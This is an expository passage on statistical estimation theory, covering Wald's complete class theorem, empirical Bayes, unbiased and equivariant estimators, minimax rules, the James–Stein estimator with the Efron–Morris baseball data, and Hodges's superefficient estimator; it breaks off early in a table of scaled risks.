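Wald studied Bayes estimators mainly because of a theorem that does not assume that any prior is correct. He called a class of estimators complete if, for every estimator outside the class, some estimator inside it is uniformly better. Someone who judges estimators only by their risk can therefore ignore everything outside a complete class.

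Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that, under weak conditions, for any estimator that is not a Bayes estimator there is a Bayes estimator with risk at least as low at every θ. His 1950 book has two stronger versions, both limited to estimators whose risk is bounded:

- Under general conditions on the model and the loss, the Bayes estimators and their limits form a complete class. An estimator is a limit in this sense if there is a sequence of priors for which its average risk gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
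- If the set of distributions in the model is also compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the loss changes continuously with the distribution, the Bayes estimators alone form a complete class.

Example B satisfies the extra conditions, since p lies between 0 and 1 inclusive. In Example A, θ can be any real number, so the parameter set is not compact.

In Example A, X̄ is a limit of Bayes estimators. For a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes estimator is X̄ × τ²/(τ² + 0.1), which is the oracle's formula for the best multiple of X̄ with τ² in place of the unknown θ². Its average risk is 0.1τ²/(τ² + 0.1), which is 0.0909 for τ² = 1 and 0.0999 for τ² = 100. The risk of X̄ is always 0.1, so the gap between the two risks tends to zero as the prior gets wider.

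Wald's proof relies on two facts he had already established. Under his conditions, a minimax estimator (one whose greatest risk is as small as possible) exists, and it is always a Bayes estimator or a limit of the kind just described.

1. Let δ₀ be any estimator that is neither a Bayes estimator nor a limit. Define a new loss by subtracting R(θ, δ₀) from the original loss at each θ. Under the new loss, δ₀ has zero risk everywhere.
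2. Let δ₁ be the minimax estimator for the new loss. Its greatest risk cannot be higher than that of δ₀, which is zero. So R(θ, δ₁) − R(θ, δ₀) ≤ 0 at every θ.
3. For any prior, the subtraction lowers the average risk of every estimator by the same amount, so it does not change which estimators are Bayes estimators or limits. Therefore δ₁ is one of them under the original loss too.
4. If δ₀ and δ₁ had the same risk everywhere, δ₀ would also be one of them. So their risks differ somewhere, and δ₁ is uniformly better.

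In the other direction, Wald gave a simple condition that makes a Bayes estimator admissible. In Example B, the prior need only give positive probability to every interval of values of p. If another estimator were uniformly better, it would have lower risk at some p and, because the risk curves are continuous, at all nearby values. Its average risk would then be lower than the Bayes estimator's, which is impossible because the Bayes estimator minimises average risk. Every beta prior therefore gives an admissible estimator.

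The theorem shows that someone who cares only about risk gains nothing by going outside the Bayes estimators and their limits. People sometimes cite it as a reason for everyone to adopt a prior, but it does not determine which prior to use, and using a Bayes estimator does not require believing the prior. For example, the share of heads has the least average risk only under priors that put all their probability on p = 0 and p = 1. If a prior gave any probability to values in between, the Bayes estimate after 25 tails would be above zero, whereas the share of heads would be zero. Nobody who uses the share of heads thinks that every coin has two heads or two tails, and one head and one tail from the same coin would disprove it.

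Multiplying the loss at each θ by a positive factor and dividing the prior density there by the same factor leaves the ranking of estimators unchanged. With the loss (a − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which penalises errors more when p is near 0 or 1, the share of heads is the Bayes estimator for the flat prior. We therefore cannot infer someone's prior from their estimator unless we also know the loss.

The theorem also does not exclude bad estimators. A constant estimator is the Bayes estimator for someone who is certain that θ equals that constant, so constant estimators belong to the class too.

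### Estimating the prior from many similar problems

Robbins considered a case where a prior exists but is unknown, and the same kind of problem comes up many times. He showed that the data from all the problems together can take the place of the prior, an approach called empirical Bayes.

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* illustrates averaging over a prior with 9,461 customers of a European car insurer. The company wants to estimate each customer's unknown average number of claims per year, λ, from one year of data. The number of claims x is assumed to have a Poisson distribution, with probability e^(−λ)λ^x/x!, and λ varies between customers with some unknown prior density g.

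The overall probability that a customer makes x claims is

m(x) = ∫ (e^(−λ)λ^x/x!) g(λ) dλ.

Under squared error, the best estimate for a customer with x claims is the posterior mean,

E[λ | x] = (1/m(x)) ∫ λ (e^(−λ)λ^x/x!) g(λ) dλ.

Since λ × λ^x/x! equals (x + 1) × λ^(x+1)/(x + 1)!, the integral is (x + 1) m(x + 1). This gives Robbins's formula:

E[λ | x] = (x + 1) m(x + 1)/m(x).

The density g now appears only through m, and we can estimate m(x) by the proportion of customers who made x claims. For customers with no claims, the estimate is 1 × 1,317/7,840, or 0.168. For the last column of the table, we instead assume that g is a gamma density and estimate its two parameters by maximum likelihood.

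| Claims in the year | Customers | Robbins's formula | Fitted gamma prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| 7 | 1 | – | – |

Maximum likelihood applied to each customer separately estimates λ by the customer's own number of claims, so it predicts no claims from the 7,840 customers in the first row. Robbins's formula works well for claim counts with many customers but becomes erratic for those with few. For example, it predicts six claims each for customers who made five, because as many customers made six claims as made five.

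The possible gain is large when the values of λ are similar. Robbins gave an example in which λ has mean 10 and variance 1. The observed count has an average squared error of 10, compared with 10/11 for the Bayes estimator. If every λ were the same, the best estimator would be the constant λ, which would have no error. This constant can't be known from a single problem, but it can be estimated accurately from thousands of similar ones.

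The method reduces the average error over all customers, but a customer whose λ is really 2 and who makes two claims gets an estimate of 0.527, which is much worse than using the count itself as the estimate. The method also assumes that the other customers are relevant to this one.

For coins with 25 tosses each, the corresponding formula for the Bayes estimator would need the distribution of heads in 26 tosses. Robbins instead estimated the best rule for 24 tosses, which loses little information. Chen and Lei (2025), in *Compound Estimation for Binomials*, use no prior. They treat every p as fixed and try to minimise the average squared error across them. Their estimator moves each observed share towards the overall share, by an amount chosen with an approximate version of Stein's unbiased risk estimate for binomial data. They prove that, under mild conditions, it has a lower average squared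 error than the observed shares. The estimates, weighted by sample size, also average exactly to the overall share, which matters when a company has to report both to a court or regulator.

An estimator's regret is the difference between its average squared error and that of someone who knows the prior. For Poisson counts, regret falls almost in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of problems. Recovering the prior itself is much slower, according to *Function estimation in the empirical Bayes setting* (2026), so the estimates can be good even when the estimated prior is not.

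In *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, on simulated Poisson problems with many different priors. On both simulated data and real data about hockey, baseball and word frequencies, the networks often had lower errors than the best classical method, which estimates the prior by maximum likelihood without assuming a family such as the gamma. The networks were also almost 100 times faster.

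Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, explained why a network trained on one collection of priors can work for others. Training it to minimise squared error on simulated problems makes it approximate the posterior mean under the distribution that generated them. That distribution is a prior over priors, and they proved that a very simple one is enough if λ has a known upper limit A. Each candidate prior consists of a few values chosen at random between 0 and A, with random weights. As the number of problems grows, the posterior over candidates concentrates around those that predict nearly the same distribution of counts as the true prior.

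The regret of the resulting Bayes estimator is at most a constant times (log n)³/(n (log log n)²), whatever the true prior is. No estimator can guarantee regret that shrinks faster than (log n)²/(n (log log n)²), so the bound is within a factor of log n of the best possible. Cannella and colleagues also proved that this Bayes estimator is admissible, whereas the classical maximum likelihood method is inadmissible whenever A is a whole number of at least 3.

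## Restricting the estimators or guarding against the worst case

Someone who does not want to choose a prior can still use the loss function to compare estimators. One option is to exclude some estimators, in the hope that one of those left has the least risk at every parameter value. Another is to judge each estimator by a single number, its greatest risk. A third, less demanding option is only to avoid estimators that some other estimator beats at every parameter value.

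### Unbiased estimators

The proof that no best estimator exists relies on constant estimators, and requiring unbiasedness excludes them. Under squared error, an unbiased estimator's risk equals its variance, so the aim becomes finding the unbiased estimator with the least variance. Wald noted in 1950 that much of the literature on estimation was about this problem, which he treated as a special case of his theory.

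In Example B, p has many unbiased estimators. One is the result of the first toss, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its variance is p(1 − p). The share of heads in the first ten tosses has a tenth of that variance, and the share in all 25 tosses has a twenty-fifth. Two theorems together show that, at any p, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the share of heads in all 25 tosses.

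### The Rao–Blackwell theorem

The first theorem, named after C. R. Rao and David Blackwell, improves an estimator with the help of a sufficient statistic T. Take any estimator δ and replace it with its average over all the data sets that have the same value of T:

η(t) = E[δ(X) | T = t].

In Example B, T is the number of heads. Let δ be the result of the first toss, and suppose that 15 of the 25 tosses land heads. All orders of the 15 heads are equally likely, so the first toss is heads with probability 15/25. The average of δ over these orders is therefore 0.6, and in general η(t) = t/25. Averaging turns an estimator that ignores 24 of the tosses into the share of heads.

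The argument for any model has three steps:

1. Anyone can calculate η without knowing θ, because the distribution of the data given T does not depend on θ. This is what makes T sufficient.
2. η has the same expected value as δ, since averaging within groups and then over the groups gives the overall average. If δ is unbiased, so is η.
3. The variance of δ is the variance of η plus the average variance of δ within the groups. The second part cannot be negative, so η never has the higher variance.

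The first toss of a fair coin has variance 0.25. Of this, 0.01 is the variance of the share of heads in 25 tosses. The other 0.24 comes from the order of the heads and tails, which gives no information about p once the number of heads is known.

The theorem also applies to biased estimators, because η has the same bias as δ. Jensen's inequality extends it to any convex loss. But the theorem does not show that η is the best unbiased estimator, because starting from a different δ might lead to a different η.

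### The Lehmann–Scheffé theorem

The second theorem, named after Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé, is that conditioning on T turns all unbiased estimators of a quantity into the same estimator if T is complete. T is complete if the only function of T with expected value zero at every θ is the one that is always zero.

For Example B, suppose that two functions of the number of heads are both unbiased for p, and let d(t) be their difference. Its expected value is zero for every p:

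Σ d(t) C(25, t) p^t (1 − p)^(25−t) = 0,

where C(25, t) is the number of ways to choose t tosses out of 25. Dividing by (1 − p)^25 and writing r for the odds p/(1 − p) gives

Σ d(t) C(25, t) r^t = 0 for every positive r.

The left-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most 25. Unless all its coefficients are zero, it can equal zero for at most 25 values of r. So every d(t) is zero, and the two functions are the same.

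Averaging any unbiased estimator of p as in the Rao–Blackwell theorem gives an unbiased function of the number of heads, with a variance that is no higher. The share of heads is the only unbiased function of the number of heads, so it has the least risk of any unbiased estimator at every p. By the same argument, X̄ is the best unbiased estimator of θ in Example A.

### What unbiasedness costs

Some quantities have no unbiased estimator. The expected value of any function of 25 tosses is a polynomial in p, so it stays below some finite limit. The odds grow without limit as p approaches 1, so they have no unbiased estimator. But if p had to be one of 26 known values below 1, a polynomial of degree at most 25 could match the odds at all of them, and an unbiased estimator would exist. *Unbiased Estimation in One-Parameter Exponential Families of the Natural Parameter with Extensions* (2025) studies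 how the existence of unbiased estimators depends on the set of allowed parameter values.

Changing the loss can also leave no best unbiased estimator. Basu (1955), in *A Note on the Theory of Unbiassed Estimation*, showed that a slight change to the definition of variance does this even for a normal mean. Capping the loss has the same effect. Suppose that the loss in Example A is the squared error up to a maximum of 1. An estimator that reports 7 with probability 0.999, and 7 + 1,000(X̄ − 7) otherwise, is almost a constant, yet it is unbiased because its average is θ whatever θ is. Its risk when θ = 7 is at most 0.001, compared with about 0.1 for X̄. Using the data less often, with a larger multiplier to keep the estimator unbiased, would reduce the risk at 7 even further.

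Even where a best unbiased estimator exists, a biased one can beat it everywhere. Suppose that ten readings come from a normal distribution whose mean and variance σ² are both unknown. Let S be the sum of the squared deviations from the sample average. S/σ² has mean 9 and variance 18, so the estimator cS has risk

σ⁴[18c² + (9c − 1)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = 1/11. The table shows the risk for three divisors, in units of σ⁴.

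| Estimator of σ² | Variance | Squared bias | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S/9 (unbiased, n − 1) | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| S/10 (maximum likelihood, n) | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| S/11 (n + 1) | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.182 |

Dividing by 11 gives the lowest risk of the three whatever σ is. Here σ⁴ multiplies the whole expression, so the best c is the same for every σ, whereas the best multiple of X̄ in Example A depended on the unknown θ.

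A more extreme case involves a count X with a Poisson distribution and unknown mean λ. The quantity to estimate is e^(−2λ), the probability of no events in the next two periods. An unbiased estimator δ must satisfy

Σ δ(x) e^(−λ)λ^x/x! = e^(−2λ) for every λ.

Multiplying both sides by e^λ gives

Σ δ(x) λ^x/x! = e^(−λ) = Σ (−1)^x λ^x/x!.

Two power series that agree for every λ have the same coefficients, so δ(x) = (−1)^x is the only unbiased estimator, and therefore the best unbiased one. After 200 events, its estimate of the probability of two periods with no events is 1. After three events, its estimate is −1, which is not a probability. Since 0 is always closer to the true value than −1, replacing −1 with 0 improves the estimator, so the best unbiased estimator is inadmissible.

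In *Estimation when using a statistic that is not sufficient*, Meeden (1987) reports Lehmann's argument that such absurd estimators arise because the data contain too little information for the problem, but blames unbiasedness more. More data does help, because with ten periods and T events in total, the unbiased estimator is 0.8^T, which is always between 0 and 1. But even a single count allows a sensible estimate, which supports Meeden's view. The maximum likelihood estimate, e^(−2X), is 0.0025 after three events, and at λ = 1 its risk is 0.28, compared with 0.98 for the unbiased estimator.

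### Equivariant estimators

Another restriction is to consider only estimators that respect the symmetry of a problem. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, give the example of measuring an object's mass. If someone adds 1 to every measurement, the estimate should also rise by 1. Statisticians call an estimator with this property translation equivariant (or translation invariant). X̄ and the median have this property, but constant estimators do not.

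Changing θ in Example A shifts all the readings by the same amount. An equivariant estimate shifts with them, so its error has the same distribution at every θ and its risk is constant. Two equivariant estimators can therefore be compared by one number each. Under squared error, the best equivariant estimator is X̄, with a risk of 0.1. For a single reading that is equally likely to fall anywhere between θ and θ + 1, the best is the reading minus a half, with a risk of 1/12. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, credit E. J. G. Pitman with finding the best equivariant estimators for location and scale problems in 1939.

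Requiring symmetry doesn't always give a best estimator. In Example B, an equivariant estimator changes its estimate from p to 1 − p when we exchange heads and tails. This excludes every constant except 0.5, which still has zero risk for a fair coin, so no equivariant estimator is best for every parameter value. The method works when the symmetries can take any parameter value to any other, as shifting the readings does.

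An equivariant estimator can also be inadmissible. Among estimators of a normal variance that respond properly to a change of units and ignore a shift in the readings, the best one divides the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by n + 1. Stein (1964), in *Inadmissibility of the usual estimator for the variance of a normal distribution*, showed that it can be improved when the mean is unknown. For ten readings, the smaller of Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)²/11 and ΣXᵢ²/12 has lower risk whatever the true mean and variance. The second formula measures spread around zero, so it changes when the readings shift, which equivariance does not allow.

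### Minimax estimators

Restricting the class can exclude good estimators along with bad ones. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, dropped the usual restriction to unbiased estimates and looked for the estimator with the smallest maximum risk. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, motivates this criterion by noting that admissibility leaves infinitely many estimators of a coin's probability of heads.

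The lecture notes *Minimax Estimation* contain a short proof that a Bayes estimator with constant risk is minimax. If its risk is c for every parameter value, its average risk under its prior is also c. Another estimator with a maximum risk below c would have an average risk below c under the same prior. But the Bayes estimator has the lowest average risk under that prior, so no such estimator exists.

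To find the minimax estimator in Example B, we therefore look for a beta prior that makes the risk constant. The Bayes estimator for a Beta(a, b) prior is (x + a)/(25 + a + b), and its risk has the numerator

25p(1 − p) + (a − (a + b)p)² = a² + (25 − 2a(a + b))p + ((a + b)² − 25)p².

This does not depend on p if (a + b)² = 25 and 2a(a + b) = 25, which gives a = b = 2.5. The minimax estimator is

(x + 2.5)/30,

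and its risk is 6.25/900, or 0.00694, for every p. After 15 heads it gives 0.583.

The share of heads has a risk of p(1 − p)/25, which reaches 0.01 for a fair coin, so the minimax estimator reduces the maximum risk by about 31%. But the share of heads has lower risk when p is below about 0.22 or above 0.78. If 2% of the products from a production line are defective, the share of defective products in a sample of 25 has a risk of 0.00078. The minimax estimator's risk is almost nine times as high, because it never gives an estimate below 0.083. Someone who averages over p with equal weights would also prefer the share of heads, whose average risk is 0.0067.

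The minimax estimator also depends on the loss. With the loss (a − p)²/(p(1 − p)), the share of heads is minimax because it has a constant risk of 1/25 and is the Bayes estimator for the flat prior.

In Example A, the minimax estimator is X̄. It is only a limit of Bayes estimators, but that is enough to prove it minimax. An estimator with a maximum risk of, say, 0.099 would have an average risk of at most 0.099 under every prior. But the least average risk under a normal prior with variance 100 is 0.0999, and wider priors bring it as close to 0.1 as we like. So no estimator can have a maximum risk below 0.1, which is a much stronger result than the earlier bound of 0.033.

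### A game against Nature

Wald connected minimax estimation to John von Neumann's theory of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In Wald's version, Nature chooses the parameter, the experimenter chooses the estimator without knowing Nature's choice, and the risk is the amount the experimenter loses to Nature.

A player in such a game often does best by choosing at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. If Nature always chose p = 0.3 and the experimenter knew this, the experimenter would report 0.3 and lose nothing. Nature does better by drawing p from a prior. Its best choice is the least favourable prior, which makes the lowest average risk the experimenter can achieve as high as possible. In Example B this prior is Beta(2.5, 2.5). The minimax estimator holds the risk to 0.00694, and no estimator has a lower average risk under this prior.

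Wald acknowledged that the comparison with a game fails in one respect, since "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. He thought it was perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if Nature did, because the experimenter does not know Nature's choice. He added that someone who rejected this attitude would still need game theory for its results on admissible estimators and complete classes.

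The objection matters in practice because the least favourable prior does not represent anyone's knowledge. For n tosses it is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), so it changes with the number of tosses, but nobody's opinion of a coin depends on how often they plan to toss it. With 25 tosses the prior is spread widely over p. With 2,500 tosses it is Beta(25, 25), which puts 95% of its probability between about 0.36 and 0.64. The minimax estimator gives the same estimates as someone who holds this prior, even though using it doesn't require choosing one.

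Minimax reasoning makes more sense when a guarantee is itself valuable. A laboratory that promises all its customers a certain accuracy, for example, has to know the greatest risk, however unlikely the worst parameter value is. Restricting the parameter's range also helps. If the factory knows that no more than 10% of its products are defective, it can minimise the greatest risk over that range alone.

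### Admissibility with one mean and with several

In Example A, X̄ is the best unbiased, best equivariant and minimax estimator. It is also admissible, which *Minimax Estimation* proves by comparing two rates. The numbers are simpler for a single observation X with mean θ and variance 1, since X then has a risk of 1 for every θ.

1. Suppose that another estimator δ is uniformly better than X. Its risk is then lower than 1 at some θ. Risk curves are continuous here, so δ has a risk of at most 1 − ε throughout some interval of length h, for some ε > 0.
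2. Average the risks over a normal prior with mean 0 and a large standard deviation τ. The prior probability of the interval is about 0.4h/τ, so the average risk of δ is lower than that of X by at least about 0.4εh/τ.
3. The Bayes estimator for this prior has an average risk of τ²/(τ² + 1), which is lower than that of X by 1/(τ² + 1). No estimator can do better than this.
4. As τ grows, 1/τ² shrinks faster than 1/τ. For a large enough τ, δ would have a lower average risk than the Bayes estimator, which is impossible.

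Now suppose that there are k observations X₁, …, X_k, independent and normal with unknown means θ₁, …, θ_k and variance 1, and that the loss is the total squared error. The usual estimator reports each Xᵢ as the estimate of θᵢ and has a risk of k. With k means, the prior probability of a small region shrinks like 1/τ^k, while the Bayes estimator's advantage still shrinks like 1/τ². The contradiction disappears when k is 3 or more. (With k = 2 the two rates are equal, so this argument is inconclusive.)

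Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that the usual estimator is admissible for one or two means but inadmissible for three or more. He had been convinced that it must always be admissible, and thanked John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to change his mind.

Stein gave an informal reason to expect this when there are many means. The expected value of ΣXᵢ² is Σθᵢ² + k, so the observations are on average further from zero than the means are. Suppose that k = 100 and that the usual estimates, which are the observations themselves, have a sum of squares of 200. Then Σθᵢ² is almost certainly close to 100. Multiplying every observation by 0.71 would reduce the sum of squares of the estimates to about 100. Multiplying by 0.5 is even better, because it reduces the total squared error from about 100 to about 50, compared with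 59 for 0.71.

The multiple 0.5 is (200 − 100)/200, or (ΣXᵢ² − k)/ΣXᵢ². It approximates the oracle's best multiple, Σθᵢ²/(Σθᵢ² + k). Plugging in an estimate failed in Example A because one observation gives very little information about the oracle's multiple. A hundred observations together determine it quite accurately.

### The James–Stein estimator

In 1961, James and Stein gave an explicit estimator that beats the usual one for every k of at least 3. With S now standing for ΣXᵢ², the estimate of θᵢ is

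(1 − (k − 2)/S) Xᵢ.

To see where k − 2 comes from, replace it with an unknown number b. The error in the ith estimate is (Xᵢ − θᵢ) − bXᵢ/S. Squaring, adding up and averaging gives the risk

k − 2b E[Σ(Xᵢ − θᵢ)Xᵢ/S] + b² E[1/S].

The last term is simple because ΣXᵢ²/S² is 1/S. For the middle term we can use the integration by parts behind Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which replaces the unknown factor Xᵢ − θᵢ with a derivative. The derivative of Xᵢ/S with respect to Xᵢ is 1/S − 2Xᵢ²/S², and adding these up over all k observations gives k/S − 2/S. The risk is therefore

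k − [2b(k − 2) − b²] E[1/S].

The expression in square brackets is positive for any b between 0 and 2(k − 2), and largest at b = k − 2. With this choice the risk is

k − (k − 2)² E[1/S],

which is below k whatever the means are. With two means the best b is zero, so nothing changes. With one mean, E[1/S] is infinite, and so is the risk of the corresponding estimator.

If all the means are zero, E[1/S] is 1/(k − 2) and the risk is 2, however many means there are. The table gives the risks for ten means.

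| Sum of the squared means | Usual estimator | James–Stein | Best multiple (needs the means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.21 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 10 | 8.62 | 8.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.40 | 9.09 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.94 | 9.90 |

The gain is large only if the means are close to zero compared with the measurement errors. One can shrink towards any other number chosen in advance by subtracting it from each observation, shrinking the differences and adding it back. If all ten means are 50, shrinking towards 50 has a risk of 2, whereas shrinking towards 0 lowers the usual estimator's risk by only about 0.003. Each version has lower risk than the usual estimator whatever the means are, but which of the two is better depends on the means. Stein noted that any admissible estimator of three or more means involves an arbitrary choice of this kind.

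The James–Stein estimator is not admissible either. If S is smaller than k − 2, the multiple is negative and every estimate has the opposite sign to its observation. Setting negative multiples to zero gives lower risk. Both versions are minimax, and so is the usual estimator, so in this problem the minimax criterion does not distinguish an estimator from others that have lower risk at every parameter value.

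The result does not depend heavily on the assumptions. James and Stein showed that similar improvements exist when the variance is unknown but the data provide a separate estimate of it, when the distribution is not normal but has finite fourth moments, and for some bounded losses.

Stigler (1990) explained Stein's result with a scatter plot of each mean θᵢ against its observation Xᵢ. Since the average observation for a given mean equals that mean, the usual estimator corresponds to the line for predicting X from θ. But the task is to predict θ from X, and the best line for that is flatter. The most extreme observations tend to be extreme partly by chance, so the means behind them are usually less extreme. Educational psychologists used this idea long before Stein. In 1923, Truman Kelley moved test scores towards the average to get better estimates of ability.

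### The baseball test

James and Stein's paper did not quickly lead to many applications. One reason was doubt about the size of the gain, which Tukey had said in 1972 would not exceed ten per cent in practice. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method on baseball players' batting averages, the proportions of official attempts ("at bats") that end in a hit. They used the averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at bats of the 1970 season to predict the players' averages for the rest of the season.

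Efron and Morris chose 45 at bats so that the normal distribution would be a good approximation while leaving most of the season to predict. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because an extreme player should be harder for the method to handle. Clemente had 45 at bats by 26 April. The other 17 were all the players whom the New York Times listed with exactly 45 at bats on 26 April or 3 May.

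Efron and Morris first transformed the averages so that each had a variance of about 1. They then shrank these values towards the average of all 18 players, which requires at least four means and replaces k − 2 with k − 3 in the formula. The formula kept only 21% of each player's distance from the group average.

| Player | First 45 at bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
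| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Swoboda | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.230 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players, all except Clemente, Swoboda and E. Rodriguez.

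Much of the gain arose because the players had similar abilities. Using the group average as the estimate for all 18 players would have produced a total error of about 5.7. Shrinkage did slightly better than that, and far better than using the early averages as estimates. The test does not show that gains of this size are typical.

### When single estimates get worse

Shrinkage lowers the total risk, but it can increase the risk for a single mean. This is unavoidable because a single observation is an admissible estimator of its own mean, and unrelated observations cannot change that. Stein worked out roughly how large the increase can be. Suppose that one of 100 means is 10 and the others are zero. ΣXᵢ² is then about 200, so the method halves every observation. The estimate of the large mean is about 5, with a squared error of about 25 instead of 1. The other 99 estimates together have a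 squared error of about 25 instead of 99. The total falls from 100 to 50, but half of the remaining error comes from one mean. With k means, the risk for one of them can rise to about k/4 times its usual value.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A baseball club choosing a whole team might accept a poor estimate for one player in exchange for better estimates of the rest. A hospital estimating each patient's dose probably should not accept an error of 5 for one patient just because the others gain more in total. Using total squared error as the loss implies that gains for some make up for losses to others, and the James–Stein result applies only if we accept this. Stein thought that little or no improvement might be possible if the loss were the largest single error.

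Efron and Morris limit the damage by capping how far the method can move any one estimate. For 18 means, a cap of 0.68 standard deviations reduces the greatest risk for a single mean from 4.60 to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the gain. In the baseball data, this cap changed Clemente's estimate from 0.290 to 0.351, very close to the actual 0.346. It also made Munson's estimate worse, and the total error rose from 5.01 to about 5.8.

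Another remedy, which Stein recommended, is to divide a large collection into groups of similar cases before shrinking. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, illustrates the problem with a comparison of the activity of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. Most of the genes probably have nothing to do with the disease, so the James–Stein formula multiplies every measured difference by 0.224. A gene with a measured difference of 4 gets an estimate of 0.90, although it may be one of the few that matter. An empirical Bayes estimate that allows for a few large effects among many tiny ones gives 2.56. Efron notes that statisticians now rarely discuss admissibility, but that shrinkage has become central to modern practice.

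The quantities do not have to be related. Vassend and colleagues discuss a version of the baseball example that adds the proportion of foreign cars in Chicago as a nineteenth quantity. Shrinking all 19 towards their common average still lowers the total risk. Suppose that 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign and 60% are domestic. The common average is below 30% whichever share we include, so shrinkage would lower the estimate of either one, and the two estimates would add up to less than 100%.

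Equivariance and admissibility can conflict. An equivariant method would give matching answers for foreign and domestic cars, but the best translation-equivariant estimator of three or more normal means is inadmissible. Vassend and colleagues note that some statisticians recommend shrinkage only when prior information singles out a point to shrink towards. Without such information, one must choose between higher total risk and an estimate that depends on an arbitrary choice of description.

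## Whether a large sample removes the difficulty

Risk curves still cross when the sample grows from ten readings to a thousand. But the risks of all good estimators shrink as data accumulate, and one estimator might eventually be at least as good as any other at every parameter value. Fisher believed that maximum likelihood was such an estimator.

### Fisher information and the limiting variance

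Let f(x; θ) be the probability or density of one observation x. The score is the slope of log f(x; θ) as θ changes. At the true θ, the score averages zero, and its average square is the Fisher information, the quantity behind Jeffreys's prior:

I(θ) = E_θ[(d/dθ log f(X; θ))²].

In Example A the score is x − θ, so the information is 1. In Example B the score is 1/p after heads and −1/(1 − p) after tails, so the information is 1/(p(1 − p)). The information is high when a small change in θ greatly changes the probability of the data. The scores of n independent observations add up, so their total information is nI(θ).

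The Fisher information I(θ) determines how widely maximum likelihood estimates spread in large samples. Let S be the slope of the whole sample's log-likelihood at the true θ. At a distance u from θ, the slope is about S − nI(θ)u, because each observation contributes an average curvature of −I(θ) to the log-likelihood. The slope is zero at the maximum, so the error of the estimate is about S/(nI(θ)). S is a sum of n independent scores, so it is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance nI(θ). Dividing by nI(θ) gives the error a variance of about 1/(nI(θ)).

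Vovk (2008), in *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability*, splits Fisher's belief into two claims:

- **The limit.** For the maximum likelihood estimator, √n times the error approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/I(θ).
- **The bound.** If √n times the error of another estimator approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v(θ), then v(θ) is at least 1/I(θ).

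The limit holds in models that are smooth enough. If the bound held at every θ, maximum likelihood would be best everywhere in the limit.

The Cramér–Rao inequality, a result from the 1940s, seemed to confirm the bound. It shows that an unbiased estimator T has variance at least 1/(nI(θ)). Differentiating E_θ[T] = θ gives E_θ[TS] = 1, where S is the score. This is the covariance of T and S, because S has mean zero. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ Var(T) × nI(θ).

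Vos (2026) stresses in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference* that a limiting distribution does not determine an estimator's bias or variance at any sample size. For example, X̄ − 1/(nX̄) has infinite mean squared error, yet if θ = 3, √n times its error has the same limiting distribution as √n times the error of X̄, with variance 1. This undermines the reasoning that Delatte (2022) attributes to statisticians in *Superefficient estimation and Le Cam's rescue*: an estimator with a normal limit centred on θ is nearly unbiased, so the inequality should apply to it.

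### Hodges's estimator

Harold Hotelling saw the flaw in the bound in 1930. He wrote to Fisher that someone who knew the true value could devise a method with arbitrarily small variance, and that this method "might happen to be adopted even if the true value were unknown". Vovk explains that the simplest such method is the constant estimator, whose limiting variance is zero if the constant equals θ. Fisher responded by considering only consistent estimators that apply the same smooth function to the observed proportions at every sample size.

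In 1951 Joseph Hodges constructed a consistent estimator that breaks the bound. It estimates a normal mean from n readings with variance 1 as follows:

- If X̄ is more than n^(−1/4) away from zero, report X̄.
- Otherwise, report 0.

The threshold n^(−1/4) tends to zero, but more slowly than the standard error of X̄, which is n^(−1/2). If θ = 0, X̄ almost always lies inside the threshold in large samples, so the estimate is exactly right. If θ is any other number, the threshold eventually becomes much smaller than the distance from θ to zero, so the estimate is almost always X̄. The limiting variance is therefore 0 at θ = 0 and 1 elsewhere, while 1/I(θ) is 1 for every θ.

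With 10,000 readings, the standard error is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1. To compare sample sizes, we multiply the risk by n, and this scaled risk is 1 for X̄ at every θ. If θ = 0, X̄ would have to be ten standard errors from zero to fall outside the threshold, so the scaled risk of Hodges's estimator is essentially 0. If θ = 0.1, X̄ falls below the threshold half the time, and the estimate is then 0, with a squared error of 0.01, or 100 after scaling. The scaled risk is therefore about 50.

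The table gives the scaled risk for four sample sizes. The threshold for a million readings is 0.0316.

| Readings | θ = 0 | θ = 0.0316 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.08 |
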